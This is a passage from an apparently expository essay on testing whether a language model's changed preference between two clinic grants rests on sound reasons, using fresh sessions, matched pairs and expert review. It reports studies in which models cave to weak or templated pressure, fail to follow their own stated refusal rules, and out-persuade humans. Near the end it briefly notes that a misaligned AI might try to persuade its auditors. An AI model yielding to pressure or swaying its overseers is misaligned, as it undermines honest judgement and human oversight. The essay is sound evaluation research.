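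There is no agreed replacement. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides the process into two stages, first revising the set of possibilities and then extending beliefs to it. Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, argues that rationality only loosely constrains the response. Schipper (2025) suggests that someone who was slightly unsure of her earlier probabilities may reasonably abandon them.

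So a large jump when the model finds the lease is not in itself a sign of irrationality. But Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can learn to anticipate awareness growth, even if they can't say what they will become aware of. If further reflection nearly always turned up hidden problems with existing clinics, a good reasoner would rate those clinics lower in advance. Changes that go the same way in case after case still need explaining, even if each comes with a newly noticed fact.

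### Weak arguments and decisive facts

A trustworthy preference should change in response to strong arguments but not weak ones. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, tested resistance to weak arguments. They had models reason about moral scenarios in four steps and used a scoring model to estimate how much each step relied on each of five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism. They called a reasoning trace consistent if the same theory dominated every step and drifting if the dominant theory changed. But a trace they call drifting may contain good reasons for each change.

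They then used three kinds of message to challenge 20 consistent and 20 drifting traces from two models, and asked each time whether the model had changed its judgement.

| Message | Consistent traces that changed | Drifting traces that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that studies favor an approach with better overall outcomes | 40% | 80% |
| Appeal to a panel of leading ethicists | 95% | 100% |
| Emotional appeal | 70% | 85% |
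| All three | 68% (41 of 60) | 88% (53 of 60) |

The overall difference has a p-value of 0.015, but this assumes that the 120 responses are independent, and they come from only 40 traces. If responses to the three messages about one trace had a correlation of 0.5, the 60 responses in each group would be equivalent to 30 independent ones, and the difference would no longer be significant at the 5% level. Huang and colleagues also counted modified judgements as changes, so there were fewer complete reversals than changes.

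The high rates in both groups are more striking, because most of the models' judgements changed in response to templated messages that said little about the case. One message claimed that the numbers supported "considering long-term impacts", which a model could cite for either judgement. A reversal after a challenge may therefore come more from the pressure than from the argument. A reviewer can measure the effect of pressure by sending an equally long message with no argument and subtracting the changes that follow it from those that follow the challenge.

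A judgement can also resist persuasion and still be wrong. In a larger set of traces, Huang and colleagues found that judgements matched the benchmark answers 63.8% of the time when one theory dominated throughout and 61.8% when the dominant theory changed at every step. The interval for the difference runs from −3 to +7 points. In their structured format, requiring a model to use a single theory lowered the match rate from 60.8% to 53.4%.

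The charity can test the other half of the requirement by adding a fact that should settle the matter. It repeats the challenge on the lease trace and adds that the landlord has just signed a ten-year renewal. On the charity's estimates, Grant A would now treat 2,400 patients and Grant B at most 1,800, so the model should return to A. The number of continuations choosing B falls from 17 to 2 out of 20. If 17 had still chosen B, the charity would have had to conclude that the preference was entrenched. For the signal trace, the charity adds that nobody outside it will hear about the grant. The number choosing B only falls from 9 to 8, so the model's remaining support for B does not seem to depend on anyone receiving a signal.

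## Asking the model again in a fresh context

After the challenge, 17 of the lease trace's 20 continuations still ended on B. But they all began with the original trace, so its wording or tone might have kept the model at B even if the lease is a weak reason. A fresh context is a new session in which the same model has not seen that trace. If the lease is a good reason to choose B, it should also move the model toward B when presented there without the rest of the trace.

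### How accumulated text changes answers

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them a task that filled their context with text, and then asked the question again. In one task, a model debated another model for ten rounds about a moral dilemma or a request that might be unsafe. In a second, it read up to 80,000 words of a political text and answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control. In a third, it researched the same texts on the web. The researchers recorded which side the model said it supported and also had it choose an action that implied a side. For example, choosing a vegan restaurant implied support for veganism.

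| Model and task | Stated beliefs that changed | Behavior that changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4, reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| Grok 4, research | 10.8% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5, research | 1.7% | 9.9% |

Research changed stated beliefs less than reading did in all six models tested, perhaps because the research agents mostly collected short excerpts and summaries. Stated beliefs and behavior often changed by different amounts. A charity that will act on the model's choice should therefore ask the new sessions to choose a grant, as the original prompt did, and not just ask for an opinion of the two clinics.

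The percentages probably overstate the effect of the added text, because some answers would have changed on a rerun without it. The researchers also picked debate questions on which different companies' models disagreed.

One of their tests bears on drift. Grok 4 changed its stated position in 90% of cases after reading three conservative texts. The researchers then blanked out the sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic, up to 200 of them, and Grok 4 still changed its position in 83% to 90% of cases. They conclude that a text's general framing matters more than its specific information. But Grok 4 also changed its position in 90% of cases when it read only the 50 closest sentences, so the relevant sentences were enough to produce the shift, though not necessary for it.

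Earlier text also affects newer models. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, make yes-or-no judgments after 5 to 50 earlier exchanges with mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. The history shifted judgments by about five percentage points on average, and by roughly twice as much when the model was initially uncertain. Five exchanges had as much effect as fifty. Temkit says the judgments shifted toward the earlier answers, but under the paper's definition of its score, the negative average would mean they shifted away. In either case, the simplest remedy is to use a new session for every item, as Temkit recommends.

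### What the new session should not see

A model tends to keep its earlier answer when that answer is in its context. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 3 12B choose between two possible latitudes for a city. In a second turn, they showed the model either its first answer or a placeholder, along with advice supposedly from another model, and had it choose again. The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice was blank, the model never changed a visible answer.

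The model favored its first answer because the prompt presented it as the model's own, not because it was simply copying. When the researchers replaced its correct answers to an easy question with wrong ones, it changed them 74.5% of the time. When the prompt credited the first answer to a different model, seeing that answer made no significant difference (33.2% changed when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden). These were mostly factual questions with one-letter answers, but GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same bias.

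Telling a model that it wrote an argument can also make the argument more persuasive to it. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed seven models arguments for wrong options on multiple-choice questions the models had answered correctly. Adding a note that the model had written the argument in an earlier session raised the share of correct answers the models abandoned by 7.1 percentage points on average, and by 18.7 points for one small model.

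*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) attached irrelevant labels to pairs of texts from the same model, and four of the five judge models moved noticeably toward the side the label favored. The charity should therefore leave out who wrote the statement, which grant the first trace chose, and the fact that the trace changed direction.

### Setting up the comparison

The charity rewrites each consideration as one neutral sentence that gives the fact and its effect on a clinic, but not which grant to choose. It adds the sentence to the original prompt and runs 20 new sessions. It also runs sessions with no addition, with an irrelevant sentence, and with a consideration that favors A. All four added sentences have 14 words.

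| Sentence added to the prompt | Number choosing B, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Irrelevant: "Both districts lie in the same county, so they may share a local newspaper." | 7 |
| For A: "The new clinic has no record, so it may treat fewer patients than planned." | 3 |
| Signal: "A new clinic is a bold choice, so it may send a stronger signal." | 8 |
| Lease: "The existing clinic's lease ends in four months, so it may lose its building." | 15 |

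The sentence stating the consideration belongs in the same message as the question. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that models were more likely to accept an argument when a user raised it after the model had answered than when the model compared it with its original answer in a single message. A follow-up message would mix the effect of the consideration with the effect of someone objecting.

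The charity should run all five versions over the same few hours, in random order, because a provider can change a model without notice. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked repeated ratings for about a month. For most models, the gap between two ratings of the same action grew only slightly with the number of days between them. For Mistral, it grew from 0.67 to about 1.0 points, mostly because of one system change in the middle of the month. If the charity ran the lease version before such a change and the others after it, it could mistake the effect of the change for an effect of the lease.

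### What the charity finds

The irrelevant sentence is the fairest baseline because it also adds text to the prompt. The lease sentence raises the share choosing B by 40 percentage points over that baseline (95% confidence interval 9 to 62). If the lease and irrelevant sentences had the same effect, a gap this large would appear in about 1 in 40 comparisons. The signal sentence raises the share by 5 points over the baseline (−23 to 32), which could easily be chance.

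These numbers also help separate the effect of each sentence from the effect of the rest of its original trace. With the lease sentence, 15 of 20 new sessions choose B, compared with 16 of 20 continuations from just after the sentence in the trace, so the rest of the trace seems to have added little. For the signal, 8 of 20 new sessions choose B, compared with 12 of 20 answers at the end of its trace. The surrounding text may account for some of that difference, but chance alone would produce a gap this large about a third of the time.

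The sentence favoring A is included to test whether a remark about the clinics moves the model toward B regardless of which option it favors. It doesn't seem to, since the model chooses B in only 3 sessions. But the model chooses B in only 5 of 20 sessions when nothing is added, so the number has little room to fall and the test is weak. A prompt on which the model is evenly split would make a better test.

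The lease comparison may slightly understate the effect, because the model sometimes finds the lease unaided in the other versions too.

### Asking about the consideration separately

The model may choose B without thinking the lease is a good reason, so the charity runs another 20 sessions for each sentence. In these, it asks whether the sentence is consistent with the prompt and whether it bears on treating as many patients as possible over the next year. These sessions are separate because a model that has just chosen B may defend that choice when it rates the reason.

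The model rates the lease relevant in 19 sessions and the signal relevant in 5, which matches its choices. If the model had called the signal irrelevant but still moved to B whenever the prompt mentioned it, the charity would have had evidence that the signal influenced the model even though the model didn't endorse it as a reason.

The ratings are weaker evidence than the choices, though. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) tested models on strong and weak arguments from earlier studies of people and found that most models did not reliably rate the strong ones higher. The charity should treat a rating as a reason to revisit its own check of the consideration against the prompt and the stated aim.

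### When a model accepts whatever it reads

The lease sentence might have worked simply because the charity put it in the prompt. Models can give a lot of weight to supplied text, even when it is short and wrong. In experiments by Nikeghbal and colleagues, a one-sentence argument for a wrong option made GPT-5.1 abandon 25.1% of its correct answers. Ten-sentence arguments were no more effective, making it abandon 21.3%. The researchers had turned reasoning off, so a model that reasons first may resist more.

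Kumaran and colleagues compared the effect of contrary advice with the effect it ought to have. Suppose a model is confident in its answer with probability c, and an adviser who is right with probability a picks the other of two options. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence in its first answer should become

c(1 − a) / (c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a)

With c at 80% and a at 70%, the rule gives 63%, a fall of 17 points. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice lowered its confidence by 2.58 times as much as the rule requires, on average. In this example, a fall that large would take its confidence to 37%, and the model would switch answers when it should have kept its first one. Advice that agreed with the model changed its confidence by nearly the right amount, 1.10 times what the rule requires.

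When Gemma's initial confidence was below 77%, it usually followed an adviser who was right half the time on two-option questions, even though such advice provides no information.

A plausible reason can also make a model accept more answers without making it better at telling right from wrong. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge answers to questions about images, with and without an explanation. Adding a plain explanation lowered the models' average rejection rate from 42.4% to 29.7% for wrong answers and from 23.3% to 12.6% for right answers.

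Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate two possible causes:

ability to distinguish = z(w) − z(r)

reluctance to accept = ½ × (z(w) + z(r))

Here w is the share of wrong answers rejected, and r is the share of right answers rejected. The function z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, with 50% at zero. With the average shares, the ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones rises only from 0.54 to 0.61, while reluctance falls from −0.46 to −0.84. When the researchers calculated both measures for each model, the average drop in reluctance was statistically clear, but the change in ability was not.

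Plain explanations lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 12.7 points, about the same as the 12.5 for deliberately persuasive ones, so neutral wording doesn't prevent the effect. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) found in *Arguments that Alter Minds* that model-written arguments for and against an answer moved people's ratings of its plausibility as well as models'.

The signal sentence is therefore the charity's most useful control for deference. It favors the same grant as the lease sentence, has the same form and sounds plausible, but has no stated connection to patients. If the model accepted any plausible reason for B, the two sentences should work about equally well, and the observed gap of 15 against 8 would then appear in about 1 in 19 comparisons. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, so the charity could repeat the test with several valid and invalid sentences.

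The results also show why the irrelevant sentence must be chosen carefully. Generic text had only a small effect, but when Cai and colleagues attached an explanation from a different question, the models rejected right answers 30.7 points more often, probably because the mismatch looked like a mistake. A sentence about a school budget could confuse the charity's model in the same way, which is why the remark about the newspaper concerns the two districts.

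### The same model in a new session

A new session removes the old text but keeps the same weights, the numbers the model learned in training. If training left the model with a false assumption about clinic leases, every new session could have it too.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested how much a model gains from seeing an error as someone else's. Tsui placed the same error either in the model's own unfinished answer or in the user's message, and measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer. The blind spot is

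1 − (success when the error is its own / success when the error is the user's)

If a model corrects 80% of the user's errors but only 40% of its own, its blind spot is 50%. The average blind spot across 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often correct their own errors but didn't do so without the added word.

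The blind spot was small or negative in reasoning models, so a reviewer of a reasoning trace should not expect a new session to find many errors just because the model no longer treats the text as its own.

Researchers had inserted most of those errors. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the models saw the same errors in a user's message, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or had it and not used it. Either way, approval from a new session is weak evidence that a consideration is free of the mistakes the model tends to make.

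*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested fresh sessions on a more realistic task, in which Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts containing 150 planted errors.

| Review | Errors found | Findings that were real errors |
|---|---|---|
| New session, text only | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| Same session, first review | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% |

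The new session scored significantly higher than a second review in the original session on a measure that combines both columns, but not significantly higher than a first review there. It also missed nearly three quarters of the errors. Song had reported a clearer advantage for the new session in an earlier version, then excluded one set of reviews after finding that most of its text appeared in the script that wrote the results. This is a small study by one author, but the correction makes the more modest result easier to trust.

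A new session may also prefer the model's own style. Song cites earlier work in which models rated their own text above comparable text from other sources. Hiding who wrote the text may not be enough if the phrasing is familiar, so a person at the charity should write the sentences. This preference may be small for arguments. When *Who Flips?* exchanged arguments between models, the model reading the argument accounted for 76.7% of the variation in how often answers changed, and the model that wrote it accounted for 12.0%.

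To check for a quirk of the first model's weights, the charity can also repeat the comparison with another company's model.

### When one sentence is not enough

A new session may reject a good consideration because a one-sentence summary leaves out the steps that support it. The point about the lease loses little when summarized this way, since the step from the lease to the building is short. But if the charity had included its patient estimates in the prompt, the model might have calculated in its trace that B is better when the existing clinic has more than a 37.5% chance of closing. A new session given only that conclusion would have to redo the calculation or accept the result without checking it.

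Adding the full calculation creates another problem, because a longer derivation can make a model more likely to accept an answer even if the derivation is unsound. Kim and Khashabi challenged models with another model's complete reasoning, a shortened version of it, or just its answer. The models were more likely to accept a challenge that included reasoning, even when its conclusion was wrong.

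The charity can handle this by adding two versions of the calculation to different sessions. In the sound version, the new clinic is open for 9 months of the year. The flawed version changes this to 11, which contradicts the estimates in the prompt and lowers the threshold from 37.5% to 12.5%. If the model accepts both versions equally often, it probably isn't checking the steps, and its approval of the sound one means little. If it accepts the sound version, catches the mistake in the flawed one and rejects the conclusion when given only that sentence, the sentence left out something the consideration needed, so the rejection doesn't count against the consideration.

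## Applying the consideration to other cases

So far, the charity has tested the lease and the signal only on its own decision. If the lease is a reason to choose Grant B because money can't treat patients without a building, similar limits should count in other decisions. For example, a theater about to lose its hall should also seem a worse use of a year's funding. If a limit like this affects the model's choice only in the clinic prompt, something specific to that prompt may be the cause.

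This test shows whether the model treats the consideration as a reason in cases beyond the lease. It can't show that the model learned anything from the lease trace, because the new sessions don't have access to it.

### Writing matched pairs

The charity first writes each consideration as a rule that doesn't mention clinics. The lease rule is that funding counts for less if the recipient can't use it for its full term. The signal rule is that a bold choice counts for more because it sends a stronger signal. A rule about clinic leases would be too narrow, because it would only produce new wordings of the same case. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used such rewordings to test something else. "Risk counts against an option" would be too broad, because it covers almost any drawback.

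The charity then writes ten matched pairs of cases for each rule. The two cases in a pair are alike except that only one contains the consideration. In one lease pair, a city must either renew a youth theater's annual grant or fund a new theater. The existing theater's hall closes in five months in one version and in five years in the other. Both versions mention a closing date, so they have the same length and subject. For the signal, the version without the consideration has an irrelevant sentence of equal length instead.

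In five of the lease pairs, the limit affects the new option, so the model should move toward the established one. Without these five, a model that chooses the new option whenever a deadline approaches could pass every pair.

Templates can help keep everything else constant. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) used causal templates to produce 400 test items from 50 scenarios. Some items differed in whether a harm was a necessary means to a good result or only a side effect. Both people and models judged the harm less permissible when it was a means.

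Each version runs in 20 new sessions that contain neither the rule nor the clinic case. Separate sessions also prevent one case from influencing the next. People, even professional philosophers, judge hypothetical cases differently depending on the order in which they see them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*.

A pair moves as predicted if the number choosing the favored option rises by at least 6 out of 20. If the consideration had no effect, a rise that large would occur at most 4% of the time. If it raised the true share choosing that option from 35% to 75% in every pair, only about 81% of pairs would move as predicted.

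### Keeping the answer out of the test

A test writer who hopes the lease will pass may write cases that make the limit look decisive. Someone who doesn't know which grant the model chose should write the pairs, perhaps using old grant applications. A second person should predict the direction of each change before any sessions run, and the charity should drop pairs on which the two disagree.

The cases should contain facts without conclusions. "The hall closes in five months" is suitable, but "so the grant would be wasted" gives the model the answer. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) examines the related problem of how assessments of moral competence change when a story already picks out the morally relevant features. But the charity has to state the limit clearly. Otherwise, most failures would only show that the model had overlooked the limit, as it usually did with the lease.

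How the writer classifies a case can also create an apparent inconsistency. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) asked models for their rules on harmful requests and then tested whether the models followed those rules. In 82% of the violations, a model complied with a request after stating that it would refuse all requests of that type. GPT-4.1, for example, ruled out giving instructions for burglary, then advised a user who wanted to convince a neighbor that part of the neighbor's yard belonged to the user. This breaks the rule only if the request counts as one for burglary instructions, which is debatable.

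### Predicting choices from explanations

Researchers use a similar test to evaluate the explanations that models give for their answers. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call it counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. They measure

precision = altered cases where the model answers as expected / altered cases where the explanation implies an answer

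The test excludes questions for which the explanation doesn't imply an answer. On yes-or-no questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%. Precision had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how plausible people found the explanations. The charity's readers may therefore find the lease convincing but be unable to predict how it affects the model in other cases.

An observer can often predict an answer without any explanation, for example by assuming that the model will repeat its first answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore compare predictions made with and without the explanation:

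normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% removes 30% of the errors. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of related cases, this reduction ranged from 11% to 37% by model. It was smallest for moral dilemmas, at 6%. When another model explained the same answer, the reduction was only 1.7 to 4.3 points smaller. Much of the benefit therefore came from having a sensible reason for the answer, rather than from the model's knowledge of itself.

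Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five models making predictions. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course and cited a principle against taking active measures. With the genders swapped, it swerved into the men. Mayne and colleagues sampled each answer only once, so a single reversal could be chance. Running both versions repeatedly would show whether it was.

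Other results depend more on how the researchers chose the altered cases. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations helped, but that the benefit varied with the type of alteration and the ability of the predicting model. With explanations written after the answer, accuracy rose by about 32 percentage points for a weaker predictor and 16 for a stronger one. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning that made their other answers easier to predict. Accuracy improved by 35 points when the altered cases involved planted cues, such as a professor's opinion, but by only 2 points on more general alterations. The improvement also didn't extend to cues against an answer, which is another reason to test considerations in both directions.

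In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) start from unexpected behavior in ordinary conversations and edit the prompts to find the cause. Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". When the researchers applied the method to reasoning models, they found many behaviors whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible reasoning. So the charity can use the trace to decide which pairs to write, but it still has to run them.

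### Consistency and rigidity

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested whether models contradict themselves within one ethical theory. They gave three small or medium-sized open models three versions of each moral scenario, translated the responses into formal logic and compared them in pairs. Up to 78% of the pairs contained a contradiction, depending on the theory and scenario. But the moral tension differed slightly between versions, so some apparent contradictions may be reasonable responses to different cases.

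A model can also be too consistent. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored models' reasoning on a scale of moral development and found almost the same level in all six dilemmas, with averages from 5.28 to 5.61. People usually vary more from one dilemma to another. A model that makes the same argument in every case isn't responding to the details of the case. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) acknowledges a related limit, that tests using irrelevant changes detect failures more reliably than they certify success. Matched pairs guard against rigidity because a model has to choose differently in the two versions to pass.

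Sometimes a change in reasoning has an obvious explanation. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) reports that more capable models reason more about duties when a dilemma involves two groups of equal size, and more about consequences when the groups differ in size. When the groups are equal, the number of people saved can't favor either one.

### Do reasons carry over between cases?

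Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar argue that people often correct their moral views by comparing cases. Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, explains their view with the story of Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter who collapsed at a family's door while fleeing the Nazis. The mother thought the family should surrender him, because the Nazis would kill them if they found him there. Her son Marius asked what another family should do if he were in Jan's position. She was repelled by the thought of a family surrendering Marius, could find no relevant difference between the two cases, and decided to help Jan.

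Her two responses were practically inconsistent, meaning they would have required incompatible actions if the cases had been the same. On Campbell and Kumar's account, a person who notices such a conflict can either revise the less tenable response or propose a relevant difference between the cases and test it on further cases. For example, Peter Singer compares refusing to save a drowning child with refusing to help a starving child abroad. Someone might object that other people could also help the starving child. Singer replies by adding bystanders to the drowning case and asking whether the duty to help disappears.

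Consistency alone doesn't determine which response to give up. The mother could have decided that a family should surrender Marius too. Similarly, a model that always preferred bold options would be consistent, but its preference could still be bad.

*The additive fallacy* (Kagan, 1988) challenges the common practice of varying one factor between matched cases, seeing whether the judgment changes, and concluding that the factor does or doesn't matter in general. That conclusion would follow if each factor always added the same amount for or against an option, as in the invented totals for the two grants, but factors can interact. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives the example of a knife and fork, which are very useful together but much less useful apart.

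The charity's own estimates contain an interaction:

patients lost = months without a building × patients treated per month

At 200 patients a month, the clinic would treat 1,600 fewer patients if it had no building for eight months, but the gap would make no difference if it wouldn't have treated anyone in those months anyway. A pair based on the second situation would show no effect, but that wouldn't mean leases never matter.

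Jonathan Dancy goes further. He is a holist about reasons: he thinks a feature that counts for an action in one case may count against it, or not at all, in another. Atomists think a reason always counts in the same direction. For example, the fact that a remark would be funny can be a reason to make it, a reason not to make it, or no reason at all (*Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016). A holist can accept that some reasons never vary, as long as they could. A holist therefore needn't expect the lease to fail in any particular pair, but would deny that a failure automatically discredits it.

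In *Ethics without reasons?*, Crisp (2007) objects that Dancy's examples are not ultimate reasons. He finds it hard to deny, for example, that causing suffering to an animal always counts against an action. The lease isn't an ultimate reason for the charity either, so its importance can vary from case to case. But given the charity's aim, treating fewer patients always counts against a grant. In *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, Cullity defends a middle position, on which some considerations can count for an action in one case and against it in another, while others always count the same way.

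Defenders of principles can also accept that context matters. A default reason counts unless something prevents it from counting. A hedged principle allows for exceptions, as in "other things equal, lying is wrong". Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that holism is compatible with principles, since a principle can list the conditions under which a feature counts. Particularists reply that any such list may be incomplete.

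The charity doesn't have to settle this dispute, because all of these views except strict atomism allow a relevant difference to explain why a consideration doesn't count in a new case. The charity should look for such a difference before it counts a failure against the lease. But any two cases differ somehow, so it also needs to check that the difference isn't just an excuse. It should state the difference without referring to the model's choice, explain how it affects the aim, and test it with a new pair of cases. It should then check whether the same exception applies to the clinics. If it does, the exception undermines the lease as a reason for Grant B.

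### The charity's results

The model moves as predicted in 8 of the 10 lease pairs and 3 of the 10 signal pairs. If both considerations were equally likely to pass, a gap this large would appear in about 1 in 14 comparisons. The table shows four of the lease pairs, including both failures.

| Decision | What ends in a few months | Favored option | Choosing it when the limit is years away | Choosing it when the limit is months away |
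|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renew a youth theater's grant or fund a new theater | Use of the existing hall | New theater | 6 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Keep a library's software or buy a new system | Support for the new system | Current software | 9 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Keep funding a vaccination team or start a screening service | Use of the team's depot | Screening service | 7 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Keep a night bus route or start another | Use of a bridge on the new route | Existing route | 11 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

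A relevant difference explains the vaccination result. The team's depot closes in four months, but the prompt says the team will finish vaccinating in the first three and then only write up the results, so losing the depot doesn't prevent any vaccinations. To test this explanation, the charity writes another pair in which the team vaccinates people throughout the year. In this pair, the number of times the model chooses the screening service rises from 6 to 15. The charity revises its rule to say that funding counts for less if the recipient can't use it for its full term and the lost time would have brought further benefit. The existing clinic would have treated patients every month, so its funding still counts for less.

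The charity finds no relevant difference in the bus case. The number choosing the existing route rose by 4, in the predicted direction but below the threshold. Even if the effect is real, chance could easily produce a result like this, but rerunning only the failures could raise the score and never lower it. The charity leaves the total at 8 and doesn't add the new vaccination pair.

It can also vary the size of the limit. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes sets of cases that differ only in a person's age, where a change in the decision can show which age matters. The charity could change the time until the theater's hall closes from two months to five, eight and fourteen. For a one-year grant, the effect should shrink as the closure gets later and disappear after twelve months. If it were just as large at fourteen months, the model would probably be responding to any mention of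 a closure.

The signal passes only three of the ten pairs, but if it had no effect anywhere, three or more passes would occur only about once in 160 tests. Only those three pairs include an audience whose reactions affect the aim: shoppers passing a store window, viewers of an advertisement, and an employer reading job applications. This fits the earlier point that a signal could be a good reason if it reached donors who would pay for more treatment. The charity noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it should check the pattern with new pairs in which the only difference is whether there is an audience.

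## Asking human experts

The matched pairs show how the model treats the lease and the signal in other decisions, but not whether people who run clinics or award grants would accept either as a reason. The charity therefore recruits five experts. Asking them only which grant they prefer would not be enough, because an expert might choose B for a reason that appears in neither trace.

### Choosing the experts and what they see

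The relevant expertise depends on the question. A clinic manager may know how often landlords refuse to renew, and someone who has opened clinics may know how long it takes to find premises. Neither has special authority to decide the charity's aim, so the trustees should settle that before the experts begin. Experts should be free to skip questions outside their field, because a guess counts as much as an informed answer in the totals. The charity picks two clinic managers, two grant officers and a health planner.

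Each expert receives the original prompt and a list of 20 considerations, which a member of staff has written as neutral sentences of similar length. The list contains the lease, the signal and 18 others, mostly from the charity's other traces. Each expert gets it in a different random order. The charity doesn't tell the experts which grant the model chose, where each point appeared in a trace, or that any of them came late.

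Presenting considerations in random order matters even when the judges are experts. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which philosophers read moral scenarios affected their judgements about as much as it affected other people's. Their follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), found order effects even among philosophers who reported expertise on the issues tested. Making them pause and consider other versions of the case didn't reduce the effects. Random order stops the effect from favoring the same consideration every time, though it can't protect an individual expert from it.

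The experts also shouldn't read the trace or discuss the case with the model, because the model's persuasiveness might sway them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change strangers' views on British policies in text conversations. The AI systems shifted agreement by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than 56 elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance.

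The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply, and the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Much of the advantage therefore came from writing more in the same time. Knowing about an issue protected participants only slightly, as the AI's lead over people was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less-informed ones.

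These participants were members of the public discussing politics, so the effect on a clinic manager reading a trace could be larger or smaller. Hackenburg and colleagues do mention AI auditors among the people a misaligned system might try to persuade. Short sentences written by staff remove most of the opportunity to persuade.

### Collecting the experts' own considerations

Before seeing the list, each expert writes down every point they think should affect the decision. If an expert mentions the lease at this stage, the idea can't have come from the model's argument.

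These notes also measure novelty better than asking experts later whether a point is new, because people who have just heard a fact often feel that they knew it all along. The charity therefore counts a consideration as novel to an expert if it is missing from that expert's notes. Experts may leave out points that seem too obvious or too minor, so the charity should ask for those in its instructions.

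The notes may also contain something that every trace missed, such as a shortage of nurses in the other district. The charity can check such a point the same way it would check a point from the model.

### Scoring each quality separately

The experts then judge whether each consideration is true (or reasonable, if it is a forecast), whether it bears on treating as many patients as possible over the next year, and whether it is important enough to change the choice of someone who would otherwise prefer the other grant. Together with novelty, this gives each consideration four scores.

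If experts gave each point only a single score for how good it is, readers couldn't tell what the experts were responding to. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), 79 researchers in language technology reviewed research ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Their overall scores correlated at 0.725 with their scores for novelty and 0.854 with excitement, but only 0.097 with feasibility, so readers could tell almost nothing from an idea's overall score about whether the reviewers thought anyone could carry it out.

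Here are the charity's results. The second row counts the experts who said yes to both truth and relevance.

| Experts, out of 5 | Lease | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Novel to them | 1 | 4 |
| True and relevant | 4 | 2 |
| Enough to reverse the choice | 3 | 1 |

The signal does well on novelty and poorly on everything else. Four experts had already written down the lease, and because they thought of it independently, their answers are the best evidence for it in the table. Their having listed it first doesn't count against the model's late change, since the lease only had to be new to the model's computation.

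The two experts who accepted the signal explained that bold grants attract donors. The model never mentioned donors, so this consideration came from the experts. If the charity knows of donors who would respond to a bold grant by paying for more treatment within the year, it should add them to the prompt and run the model again.

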